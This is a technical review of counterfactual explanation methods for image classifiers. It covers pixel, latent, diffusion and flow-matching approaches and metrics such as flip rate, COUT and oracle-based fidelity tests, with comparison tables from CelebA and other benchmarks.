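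The mixture exists only inside the network, so the explanation consists of two outlined regions, such as the beaks of the auklet and the cormorant. Goyal and colleagues call it faithful by design because the classifier's own layers score every replacement. This argument is only partly convincing, since a grid with one cell from another image may be unlike anything the later layers processed during training. The deletion test has the same problem with blacked-out pixels.

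Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, found that the search can replace a wing with a head, a change that may alter the classifier's decision but makes no sense to a reader. They added a second network, trained without labels, that produces similar features for the same body part, and used it to favour replacements between matching parts. The similarity scores take little computation, so they also used them to discard 90% of the candidate replacements before running the classifier. Searching ten target-class pictures then takes about as many trials as searching one did before.

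Swapping can still show only what the available photographs contain. To show a green version of a particular red pepper, it would need a photograph of a green pepper with nearly the same shape.

### Searching the latent space of a generator

A generative model can produce a picture that nobody has taken. Two older kinds are the autoencoder, in which one network compresses pictures into short codes and another reconstructs them, and the GAN (generative adversarial network), whose generator learns to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. Both describe a picture by a latent code, and the search moves through codes rather than pixels. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, write the objective in essentially this form:

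$$\min_{z}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\big(f(G(z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d\big(G(z_0),\, G(z)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $z_0$ is the code of the original picture, and the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is small when the classifier assigns the generated picture to the target class $y'$. The optimization can no longer easily reach the target class by adding an invisible pixel pattern, because the generator rarely produces one.

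DiVE (2021) searches the latent space of an autoencoder for several different edits. PIECE (2021) compares the features in the classifier's last hidden layer with their usual values in the target class, moves the unusual ones to typical values, and uses a GAN to find a picture with the new features. Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals uses a normalizing flow, a network that is exactly invertible, so encoding and decoding a picture returns it unchanged. With an autoencoder or a GAN, the reconstruction usually differs from the original, so if an earring disappears, the reader can't tell whether the classifier used it or it was lost in encoding. Oueslati and colleagues add that autoencoders tend to give blurry pictures and that GANs are often unstable to train.

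Cao and colleagues identify two further problems with latent search. The gradient can fade before the search reaches a distant target class, especially if the path leads through other classes. An ordinary latent code also mixes features that define a class, such as a digit's identity, with features that don't, such as the writer's style, so changing one changes the other. In their test on handwritten digits, latent search produced the target class in 82.8% of cases, compared with 98.7% for their own method using the same autoencoder.

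Another option is to build the classifier's output into the generator during training, so that users can keep a picture's style and change only its class. This avoids the fading gradient but usually requires a new generator for every classifier. C3LT (2022) learns a pair of transformations for every pair of classes, which Sevellec and colleagues consider impractical when there are many classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet task form 499,500.

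### Noising the input and guiding the denoising

Diffusion models give sharper pictures than most autoencoders and train more stably than GANs. During training, the model receives photographs with a known amount of random noise and learns to predict the noise. The noisy version of a picture $x$ at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

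where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. When it is 0.64, for example, the result is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. To create a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

A counterfactual method adds noise only up to an intermediate step. DiME and its successor MaskDiME divide the noise schedule into 200 steps and start denoising from step 60. The noise at that step removes enough detail that denoising can change the shape of the mouth, but leaves the pose, the background and most of the person's identity intact.

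Without guidance, denoising would return something close to the original. Bayes' rule shows how to steer it towards a class $y$:

$$\nabla_{z}\log p(z\mid y) = \nabla_{z}\log p(z) + \nabla_{z}\log p(y\mid z)$$

The first term on the right points towards plausible pictures, and the diffusion model supplies it. The second points towards pictures that the classifier would label $y$, and it is the classifier's gradient. In practice, each denoising step draws the next picture from a normal distribution with a shifted mean:

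$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla_{z_t} L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from the diffusion model. In DiME, the loss $L$ is a weighted sum of three parts. One is small when the classifier favours the target class, one compares the edited and original pictures by their features in another network, and one adds up the differences between pixel values. DiME tries the weights 8, 10 and 15 for the classification part until the decision changes.

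An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean photographs, so its output and gradient are unreliable for a noisy picture. A developer could train a second classifier on noisy pictures to guide the edit, but the edit would then reflect that classifier instead of the one being explained. Diffusion methods for explaining an existing classifier therefore estimate a clean picture $x_t$ from the noisy picture $z_t$ at each step, compute the loss on $x_t$, and pass the gradient back to $z_t$.

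### Full denoising or a one-step estimate

DiME obtains the clean picture by running a full unguided denoising from the current noise level at every guided step. This gives the classifier sharp pictures, but most of the computation goes into pictures that the method discards. Starting from step 60, DiME needs roughly 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, close to the 1,800 or so that Oueslati and colleagues report. The total grows with the square of the starting step.

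FastDiME (2024) and MaskDiME use a shortcut known as Tweedie's formula. It solves the noising equation for the clean picture, with the model's prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ in place of the true noise:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This takes one run of the network. However, many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, and the formula estimates their average, which is blurry when there is a lot of noise.

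*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. On CelebA faces with the "smiling" label, replacing DiME's full denoising with the one-step estimate and changing nothing else lowered the flip rate, the share of attempts that change the decision as intended, from 97.2% to 55.2%. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, rose from 3.17 to 95.76 (lower is better). FastDiME also uses the estimate, together with a mask, and reaches a flip rate of 99.0% and an FID of 4.18 on the same task, so evidently a method that uses the estimate has to compensate for it elsewhere.

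### Confining the edit to part of the picture

DiME's guidance acts on the whole image, so the hair and the background can change along with the mouth. FastDiME limits this with a mask based on the pixel differences between the edited image and the original. In Guo and colleagues' visualisations, a mask of this kind barely narrowed the edit compared with using no mask.

ACE (2023), from the group that developed DiME, goes back to the adversarial attack and filters it. At each iteration, it adds noise to the current picture, denoises it, classifies the cleaned picture, and backpropagates through both the classifier and the denoising steps. If $D$ stands for noising and denoising together, the chain rule gives the gradient

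$$\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x))\big) = J_D(x)^{\top}\, \nabla L\big(f(D(x))\big)$$

where the gradient on the right is taken with respect to the cleaned picture and $J_D$ records how that picture changes when the input does. Denoising removes most invisible patterns, so adding one to the input hardly changes the output, and $J_D$ suppresses that direction. A change to the shape of the mouth survives denoising and keeps its gradient. Bender and colleagues describe this as removing the part of the gradient that doesn't align with the data manifold.

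ACE then compares the result with the original, marks the pixels that changed most, and resets the rest. A procedure called RePaint regenerates the marked region to fit its surroundings. Because ACE does this only once, at the end, it can spoil other qualities of the counterfactual. For example, resetting a region may undo a change that the decision depended on.

RCSB (2025) fixes the region to edit in advance. It runs Integrated Gradients on the original picture to find the important pixels, and a generative model related to diffusion fills in only that region. Errors in the saliency map therefore affect the counterfactual. If the map misses the copyright tag, for example, RCSB can't edit it. A fixed region also fits badly when the edit changes shapes, since a smile moves the cheeks as well as the lips.

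MaskDiME recomputes the region at every denoising step. It takes the classifier's gradient on the current clean estimate, ignores the signs, averages over the three colours, and selects the pixels with the largest values, the top 5% for smiles and 10% for age. On a 128 by 128 face, 5% is about 820 pixels. Two masks then control the update:

$$z_{t-1} = M^z_t\odot z^{\text{guided}}_{t-1} + (1-M^z_t)\odot \tilde z_{t-1}, \qquad x_{t-1} = M^x_t\odot \hat x_0 + (1-M^x_t)\odot x$$

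Outside the mask $M^z_t$, the noisy picture is replaced by the original photograph with the matching amount of noise, $\tilde z_{t-1}$. The narrower mask $M^x_t$ keeps only the strongest half of the selected pixels, or the strongest quarter for the higher-resolution CelebA-HQ faces. Outside this narrower mask, the clean picture given to the classifier is the same as the original. Dilating both masks slightly makes their regions more coherent.

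Guo and colleagues introduced the narrower mask because the classifier's gradient weakened as the image approached the target class, and the losses that preserve the original then dominated. If less of the edit reaches the classifier, its gradient presumably stays strong for longer. They also multiply the whole gradient by a constant $s$, set to 8 for these faces. The ablation on CelebA smiles shows what each part adds. COUT (Counterfactual Output Transition) measures how decisively the classifier's output moves to the target class as the edit is applied, and higher is better.

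| Variant | FID | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 0.53 | 97.2% |
| One-step estimate, $s=1$, no mask | 95.76 | −0.16 | 55.2% |
| One-step estimate, $s=8$, no mask | 15.94 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Fixed mask | 4.21 | 0.70 | 99.7% |
| Adaptive masks of equal size | 0.71 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Full MaskDiME, narrower clean mask | 0.71 | 0.87 | 100% |

The stronger gradient alone brings the flip rate to 100% and gives the highest COUT in the table, despite visible artefacts. The masks account for most of the further drop in FID, from 15.94 to 0.71. Part of that drop occurs because a masked counterfactual copies most of its pixels from a real photograph, which would improve FID even if the edited region looked no better. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large unmodified regions can bias the measure. The comparison between fixed and adaptive masks is more informative, because both copy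 pixels and their FID still differs by a factor of about six.

MaskDiME's dependence on the gradient is also its main weakness. Guo and colleagues report that noisy gradients can misplace the masks on tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet.

### Refinement at one noise level

In all the methods derived from DiME, the noise shrinks as the edit proceeds. Early steps can make large changes but are hard to confine, while late steps are precise but may no longer form a smile. FiRe, the method of Zeng and colleagues, removes this constraint by keeping the noise level fixed. It mixes 60% of the picture with 40% noise, then adjusts the noisy picture up to 15 times at that level.

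FiRe also replaces Tweedie's formula with a generator called Pixel Mean Flow, which predicts a clean picture from a noisy one in a single run. Each round predicts the clean picture, computes the classification and similarity losses on it, and backpropagates through the generator to update the noisy picture. The total number of runs is therefore small, but the method requires training the generator for each kind of image first.

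FiRe uses different masks from MaskDiME because its edits accumulate in the same noisy picture. If a region dropped out of the mask after one round, the half-finished change there would disappear, so FiRe allows changes to the noisy picture wherever any earlier mask did. A separate soft-edged mask, recomputed from a SmoothGrad map each round, controls which changes appear in the clean picture.

The size of each update also adapts. With a base size $\eta$ of 0.02 and a maximum of $K = 15$ rounds, round $k$ after the initial one uses

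$$\eta_k = \eta\,\frac{k}{K-1}\left[\frac{0.85 - p}{0.85}\right]_+$$

where $p$ is the current probability of the target class and the brackets turn negative values into zero. At round 7 with $p = 0.425$, the step size is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. Once $p$ reaches 0.85, the method stops and returns the picture.

Zeng and colleagues built the method up piece by piece on CelebA-HQ smiles:

| Variant | FID | COUT | Flip rate |
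|---|---|---|---|
| One guided step | 27.36 | 0.67 | 41.6% |
| 15 steps with falling noise | 31.49 | 0.81 | 90.3% |
| 15 steps at one noise level | 19.13 | 0.88 | 95.2% |
| … with a MaskDiME-style mask | 9.41 | 0.71 | 93.7% |
| … with FiRe's masks | 3.97 | 0.68 | 99.9% |
| … and adaptive step size | 3.47 | 0.66 | 99.9% |
| … and early stopping (full FiRe) | 1.98 | 0.62 | 99.9% |

The fixed noise level beats the falling one on all three measures with the same generator and number of steps, which is good evidence for the central idea. The level chosen also matters a lot. With 20% noise the flip rate dropped to 87.3%, while with 80% it stayed at 99.9% but FID rose to 12.6.

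From the third row on, FID and COUT both fall with every addition. Early stopping, for example, improves FID from 3.47 to 1.98 but lowers COUT from 0.66 to 0.62. Zeng and colleagues defend this as a preference for the earliest sufficient edit, and the stopping rule does at least require a clear majority for the target class. But if fidelity includes a strong response from the classifier, as Bender and colleagues hold, the lower COUT is a loss of fidelity.

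### Latent and text-guided diffusion

Several methods save computation by running the diffusion on compressed pictures. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, represents a 256 by 256 colour picture with 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. However, decoding can alter parts of the picture that the edit was supposed to leave alone, a problem that earlier methods also had.

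LDCE works in such a compressed space. It uses the classifier's gradient only in patches where the gradient is consistent with what the diffusion model has learned about the target class. This "consensus" filter should remove much of the adversarial guidance, but it may also remove guidance that an auditor needs. For example, if the classifier uses a copyright tag to predict smiling but the diffusion model doesn't associate the two, the filter may discard the gradient in the patches that contain the tag.

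TIME (2024) treats the classifier as a black box, without using its gradients. It learns text embeddings, the numerical codes a text-to-image model uses to represent words, from images the classifier has labelled, then swaps the embedding of one class for that of another. The classifier influences the edit only through those labels, so the edit can include differences between the two groups of images that the classifier doesn't use.

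### Flow matching

Flow matching is a newer way to train generators. It takes a starting point $z_0$ and an end point $z_1$, picks a random position on the straight line between them, $(1-t)z_0 + t z_1$, and trains a network to predict the direction of travel, $z_1 - z_0$. After training on many pairs, the network can move a new starting point to a plausible end point in small steps.

LeapFactual applies this to the latent codes of an existing autoencoder or GAN. The flow runs between random noise and the codes of pictures, and the network also receives the class that the classifier assigned to each picture. To make a counterfactual, the method runs the flow backwards under the original class to remove information about that class, then forwards under the target class to add information about the new one. Cao and colleagues call these steps lifting and landing. A full pass in both directions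 would replace all the class information and could lose some of the picture's individual features, so the method takes many partial leaps and stops once the classifier's decision changes.

The method needs only labels, which could even come from people. To simulate a person sorting faces into smiling and not smiling, Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Five leaps produced the target label for 70.6% of 1,024 faces. Twenty leaps raised this to 99.3%, but the resulting images were slightly less similar to the originals.

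An optional stage called injection uses a slightly larger step for landing than for lifting, which pushes the image deeper into the target class. In an experiment with galaxy photographs, adding these images to the training data raised a weak classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding ordinary counterfactuals lowered it to 79.7%. The deeper edits seem to show the target class's real features better, which makes them good training data. They are not necessarily good explanations, because the weak classifier may have changed its decision well before those features appeared.

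CounterFlow, the method of Sevellec and colleagues, learns a flow directly from one class of pictures to another, without the noise or the compression. In training, it pairs each picture with the most similar one from a random batch of the target class. An additional loss penalises the flow if small steps along it don't lead to the target label, and this penalty grows towards the end of the path. A single network handles all pairs of classes, and generating a counterfactual requires no classifier gradients.

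The decision usually changes early on the path, and the remaining steps make the picture more typical of its new class. Sevellec and colleagues see this as a sign of plausibility, but it is a drawback for a reader who wants to understand the classifier, because the final picture mixes the changes that affected the decision with later ones. The published tests cover only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which are all small images.

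CLEAR, a method from the same research group as MaskDiME and FiRe, addresses a conflict between the generator and the classifier. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use a pretrained flow on compressed pictures, which at each step supplies a direction $v$ towards a natural picture. The classifier's gradient supplies a direction $u$ towards the target class, and the two may partly oppose each other. When they do, the method splits $u$ into a part parallel to $v$ and a part perpendicular to it, and shrinks only the parallel part:

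$$\hat u = u_\perp + (1-\beta)\,u_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3, for instance, $\beta$ is 0.6 and 40% of the opposing part remains. If the cosine is −0.5 or below, none of it remains.

On CelebA-HQ smiles, keeping all of the opposing part gave an FID of 4.47 and a flip rate of 99.7%, and removing all of it gave 3.66 and 95.6%. The graded version gave 2.18 and 99.6%. To limit compression damage, CLEAR also copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. Without this step, FID rose to 3.52.

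### Concepts as the unit of editing

C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, builds a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", into a diffusion model. The model learns to predict these concepts from noisy pictures and to denoise accordingly. A user flips one concept, and the method exaggerates the difference between the noise predictions with and without the new concept vector $c'$:

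$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c') - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

The recommended $w = 3$ multiplies the difference by four. The method doesn't need a classifier to find the direction of the edit from noisy images, but it does use a classifier's gradient to make a mask that limits the edit. Outside the mask, it pulls the image back towards the original.

The edits closely follow correlations in the training data. When Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on women's faces, a rare combination in CelebA, the flip rate was 1.3%, compared with 74.8% for a diffusion method guided by a classifier. They count this as a strength because the diffusion method's beards looked pasted on. But an auditor may want to know how a classifier handles unusual combinations. C-VCE also changes what the user names, whether or not the classifier relies on it.

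### Stand-ins for the classifier

Bender and colleagues deal with the classifier's local irregularities by searching on a smoothed copy of it. Their method, SCE, trains a surrogate network to imitate the classifier on ordinary pictures, blends of pictures and adversarial examples, and gives it activation functions without sharp bends. The idea is related to SmoothGrad, but SCE builds the smoothing into the network. Like ACE, SCE follows the gradient through a diffusion model, but it uses the surrogate's gradient and stops only when the original classifier's decision changes. It runs RePaint at every iteration, so the search considers only edits that leave most of the picture unchanged. On an artificial task, 36% of SCE's attempts changed the decisions of both the classifier and a separately trained imitation of it, while none of ACE's did.

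SCE also has a diversity lock, which prevents each new counterfactual from repeating the changes made in earlier ones. If the first edit removed a bow tie, the second must keep the bow tie and change something else that matters, such as a hat. Most pictures yield only one or two distinct counterfactuals this way. Most diffusion methods vary their results only through random noise, which may not produce much variety. Over five runs per face, Guo and colleagues measured an average perceptual distance between results of 0.017 for ACE and 0.040 for MaskDiME. DiME reached 0.214, which they attribute partly to irrelevant changes in the background.

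Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replace the classifier with a much simpler stand-in. They represent a picture by its embedding $z$ in a large pretrained model such as CLIP and fit a linear function $w^\top z$ that imitates the classifier's decision. The embedding space has a set of separate directions $v_k$, ideally one per feature. For each direction, a closed formula gives the edit:

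$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ gives $w^\top z' = -w^\top z$, so the linear function always reverses its decision with the same margin. A diffusion decoder then turns $z'$ into an image. This requires no iterative search, and each direction yields its own counterfactual. However, if the linear function hardly depends on a direction $v_k$, $w^\top v_k$ is close to zero and the edit becomes very large. The reversal is also guaranteed only for the linear function, so a user still has to check whether the original classifier changes its decision.

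### What each method requires

These differences determine which methods a user can apply at all.

| Method | Classifier gradients | Generator | Other classifier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | Yes | None | Robust version, for visible edits |
| Region swapping | Not for the exhaustive search, but needs internal layers | None, only target-class pictures | No |
| DiVE and similar latent search | Yes | One per kind of image | No |
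| DiME, FastDiME, ACE, RCSB, MaskDiME, FiRe | Yes | One per kind of image | No |
| LDCE, CLEAR | Yes | Pretrained latent model | No |
| TIME | No | Pretrained, with text embeddings learned for each classifier | No |
| LeapFactual | No | Pretrained, plus a flow for each classifier | No |
| CounterFlow | During training only | New flow for each classifier | No |
| C-VCE | For the mask only | Retrained with concept labels | Built-in concept predictor |
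| SCE | Of the surrogate | One per kind of image | Smoothed copy |
| Bender and Morik's method | No | Decoder for the pretrained embeddings | Linear copy |

DVCE (2022), another diffusion method, needs gradients from both the classifier and a second, robust network. It uses the robust network's gradient but keeps its direction within a fixed angle of the classifier's gradient.

An outside auditor who can submit pictures and see only the labels must use a method that needs no gradients, or train an imitation of the classifier and explain that instead. For a developer with full access, the generator is often the bigger concern. A hospital that updates its classifier every month could keep using MaskDiME with the same diffusion model, but it would have to retrain CounterFlow after every update.

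## Testing whether a counterfactual is faithful to the classifier

Once a method has produced a counterfactual of the smiling woman, the easiest check is whether the classifier now labels her "not smiling". The flip rate is the share of attempts that pass:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Many papers call this validity, but they don't all define it the same way. With more than two classes, an edit can leave the original class without reaching the target class. *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022), which introduced C3LT, counts only edits that reach the target. The formula in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) counts any change of decision, so an edit meant to turn a 3 into an 8 would pass even if the classifier labelled the result a 5.

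Results also depend on which images are counted. Khorram and Li compared methods only on images for which every method found a solution, so their results leave out the searches that never converged. Chowdhury and colleagues list such failures separately. CEM, which searches over pixels, found no counterfactual for 46.4% of their test images from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

Even a flip rate of 100% proves little, as Khorram and Li showed by running PGD, a standard adversarial attack, alongside the explanation methods. The attack reached the target class for 99.8% of handwritten digits and 100% of clothing pictures, and C3LT reached it for 99.9% and 100%. The region swapping of Goyal and colleagues, with its objective changed to aim at a chosen class, reached it for only 23.1% and 14.5%. A ranking by flip rate would put the attack level with C3LT and far above region swapping,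 even though region swapping takes its material from real photographs.

### COUT

Khorram and Li proposed COUT to measure how quickly the decision changes as well as whether it does. The calculation resembles the deletion and insertion tests for saliency maps. It sorts the pixels by how much the edit changed them, then copies them from the counterfactual into the original in $T$ batches, largest changes first. After each batch the classifier gives a probability $p_k$ for the original class $y$ and for the target class $y'$. With $x^{(0)}$ as the original picture and $x^{(T)}$ as the finished counterfactual,

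$$\mathrm{AUPC}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{p_k(x^{(t)}) + p_k(x^{(t+1)})}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{COUT} = \mathrm{AUPC}_{y'} - \mathrm{AUPC}_{y}$$

averaged over all test images. The score runs from −1 to 1. Here are invented probabilities for two edits of the same face:

| Share of pixels copied | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not smiling", edit concentrated on the mouth | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
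| "Not smiling", edit spread over the face | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The areas are 0.7375 for the first edit and 0.325 for the second. With only two classes, the other class's curve is the mirror image, so COUT is twice the area minus one, or 0.475 and −0.35 respectively. Both edits flip the decision and end at the same confidence.

COUT separated the attack from C3LT. The attack scored 0.471 on digits and 0.251 on clothing, while C3LT scored 0.948 and 0.906. But I would not conclude that COUT detects adversarial examples in general, because this attack was not subtle.

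On digits it changed the average pixel value about three times as much as C3LT did (0.229 against 0.072), and COUT penalises changes that are spread out. A small, concentrated adversarial pattern could still score well, because every probability in the formula comes from the classifier being explained. MaskDiME's ablation also suggests that flawed counterfactuals can score well, since the variant with the highest COUT had visible artefacts.

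The partly edited pictures also combine parts of two images, which raises the same doubt as blacked-out pixels in the deletion test. A negative COUT score can mean that the edits reached the target class slowly or that they never reached it. Region swapping scored −0.557 on digits mainly because most of its edits never reached the target class. COUT should therefore be reported with the flip rate, to help distinguish the two cases.

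### Blurring the edit

If an edit works only through a fine pixel pattern, a slight blur should undo its effect. Chowdhury and colleagues blur each counterfactual and measure again how often the classifier's prediction flips, a score they call denoised validity. On digits, C3LT's score fell from 100% to 79%, and the score of ExpGAN, which paints a generated patch into the picture, fell to 61%.

Their own control undermines the test, though. The PGD attack kept 74% of its flips on digits after blurring, more than ExpGAN did, and its flip rate on microscope images of blood cells was 99% both before and after. For CEM, the flip rate on blood cells rose from 14% to 44%, so the blur must push some pictures towards the target class. The test should at least include blurring the unedited pictures and counting how many change class.

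### Transfer to a copy of the classifier

A more promising test is the one that most of DiME's edits failed on the tagged faces. Bender and colleagues try the successful edits on a distilled copy of the classifier, meaning a second network trained to imitate it. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also flip the copy:

$$\mathrm{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

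This rate excludes failed attempts, so a method that rarely succeeds can still score well. Multiplying this rate by the flip rate gives the share of all attempts that produced a transferable flip. On the faces with the planted copyright tag, that share is about 11% for DiME (0.885 × 0.124) and about 19% for ACE (0.340 × 0.559), even though ACE flipped far fewer decisions.

A published non-adversarial rate is easier to judge when it appears with how often the copy agrees with the original classifier on real pictures, because an imperfect copy also rejects some sound counterfactuals. A counterfactual that fails the test may still be faithful to the classifier if it relies on a quirk found only in that network's weights, and someone worried about attacks would want to know about that quirk. The rate is narrower than fidelity because it measures whether an edit reveals something general about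 how the classifier decides, which is usually what people want from an explanation.

*Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models* (Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu, 2025) retrained a digit classifier ten times from different random starts. REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's latent space for counterfactuals, altered every 1 in the test so that the original two-class network classified it as an 8, but the retrained networks classified only 80.5% of the altered images as 8s. When the task had more classes, the figure rose to 95.4%. The counterfactuals were therefore more fragile on the simpler task, which Sahatova and colleagues had not expected.

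Their results also show that an invalidation rate can mislead when it is calculated over all cases, including those that never reached the target class. In the two-class task, CounteRGAN, which generates a change to add to the picture, had an invalidation rate of 1.5%, compared with 19.5% for REVISE. But CounteRGAN initially reached the target class in only 15% of cases, so about a tenth of its working counterfactuals failed.

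### An oracle trained on the true labels

Hvilshøj and colleagues use a second network of a different kind. Their oracle is a classifier trained separately on the dataset's labels, without reference to the first classifier's outputs. The oracle score is the share of successful counterfactuals on which the two networks agree:

$$\text{Oracle} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i) = o(x'_i)\big]$$

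where $f$ is the classifier's decision and $o$ is the oracle's.

An oracle and a distilled copy may give similar results for an accurate classifier, but they can give opposite results for a flawed one. Suppose that our smile classifier relies mostly on the copyright tag, and a method correctly explains this by erasing the tag and leaving the smile alone. The classifier switches to "not smiling". An oracle trained on faces without the tag still classifies the face as smiling, so the explanation fails the test. A distilled copy has learned the same reliance on the tag, so it switches too and the explanation passes. With the oracle, a method would pass by closing the mouth, which is the change a good classifier would respond to.

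This difference depends on the training pictures. If the tag and the smile always occur together in the pictures used for distillation, the copy can match the classifier's outputs from the mouth alone and may never learn to use the tag. An oracle trained on the same tagged faces may also learn the same flaw as the classifier.

Cao and colleagues deliberately make the opposite choice. They distinguish the boundary a classifier has learned from the true boundary between classes, and consider a counterfactual potentially misleading if it crosses only the learned one. For example, a picture that the classifier calls a 6 may lack the features of a real 6. But a picture that the classifier wrongly calls a 6 is among the most useful results a method could give an auditor.

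The oracle score also varies with the oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same set of digit counterfactuals twice, changing only the range of the pixel values and training new networks to match. The score for Wachter and colleagues' plain pixel search fell from 73.4% to 48.3%, while the score for a method based on an invertible generator stayed at about 92–93%. On CelebA-HQ faces, the pixel search scored 82.8%, although Hvilshøj and colleagues describe its changes as adversarial-like. Agreement with an independent network evidently doesn't rule out adversarial examples, some of which transfer between networks.

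Their other proposal, the Label Variation Score, gives more detail. It uses a separate oracle $o_l$ for each labelled attribute $l$ and measures how much that oracle's output changes between the original and the counterfactual:

$$\mathrm{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(o_l(x_i)\,\|\,o_l(x'_i)\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If a counterfactual is meant to add make-up to a face, the score for "lipstick" may reasonably rise, but the score for "smiling" should stay low.

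Hvilshøj and colleagues tested this on FakeMNIST, where the labels are random with respect to the digits and a few coloured pixels in the top left corner indicate the label. A faithful counterfactual should therefore change only those pixels. The generator-based method changed the corner but not the digit, and scored zero on the digit labels. The pixel search and a third method, which guides the search with an autoencoder, both altered the digits needlessly. The comparison is a little uneven because the generator-based method uses one invertible network both to classify and to generate, so it explained a different classifier from the other two.

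### Planted features, the dominant rate and gain

FakeMNIST uses a planted feature, a cue that the experimenter ties to the class so that the correct explanation is known in advance. Bender and colleagues based two further measures on this idea.

The dominant rate concerns two features that compete for influence over the decision. One of them, the dominant feature, usually covers more pixels. The experimenter determines how often it outweighs the other in the classifier's decisions ($R_{\text{true}}$) and how often it changes in the counterfactuals ($R_{\text{actual}}$):

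$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

If a feature dominates in 90% of pictures and the counterfactuals change it in 72%, the dominant rate is 72/90, or 80%. Bender and colleagues treat higher scores as better, but a rate above 100% means the edits change the feature more often than it dominates, so the ideal is presumably 100%.

Gain measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the true features looks at each counterfactual and proposes additions to the training data. If an edit erased the tag and the classifier stopped seeing a smile, for example, the picture can go back into the training set labelled "smiling". After retraining, the experimenter measures accuracy on test pictures in which the planted cue no longer goes with the class:

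$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{\mathrm{Err}_{\text{before}}}$$

An improvement from 60% to 88% accuracy removes 28 of the 40 percentage points of error, a gain of 70%. If retraining makes the classifier worse, the gain is negative.

Gain is the most practical of these measures, but it measures fidelity least directly. Training on realistic new images can improve a classifier whether or not they show which features it was using. LeapFactual's deeper edits improved a weak galaxy classifier in roughly this way. A useful baseline would be to run the same loop with edits made without consulting the classifier.

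### Four diffusion methods on six tasks

Bender and colleagues compared ACE, DiME, FastDiME and their own method, SCE, on six combinations of data and classifier. All four methods used the same implementation of a diffusion model.

Two of the tasks use ordinary CelebA faces. A ResNet-18 (a fairly small convolutional network) learns to recognise smiling in one and blond hair in the other, and hair covers many more pixels than a mouth. Two more use smiling faces with the planted copyright tag, one with a ResNet-18 and one with a vision transformer. The fifth task, Square, uses artificial pictures that vary only in the brightness of a square, its horizontal and vertical position, and the brightness of the background. The label should depend on the square, but the background's brightness correlates with it, and the classifier learns to use the background. The last task uses Camelyon17, a collection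 of microscope images of tissue. Bender and colleagues selected images so that the hospital of origin correlated with whether the tissue was malignant, which meant the classifier could learn to recognise the hospital.

Each cell below gives the flip rate, then the non-adversarial rate, in percent.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
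| Blond hair | 51.0 / 80.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Smile with tag, transformer | 59.0 / 54.6 | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
| Square | 3.4 / 100.0 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

On plain smiles, ACE beats SCE on both measures. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that produce a transferable flip, which is 97% for ACE, 91% for DiME, 78% for FastDiME and 75% for SCE. Bender and colleagues note that every method does well on this task and that the others are harder because the classes lie further apart. Comparing methods only on CelebA smiles, as is common in this field, would miss most of the differences between them.

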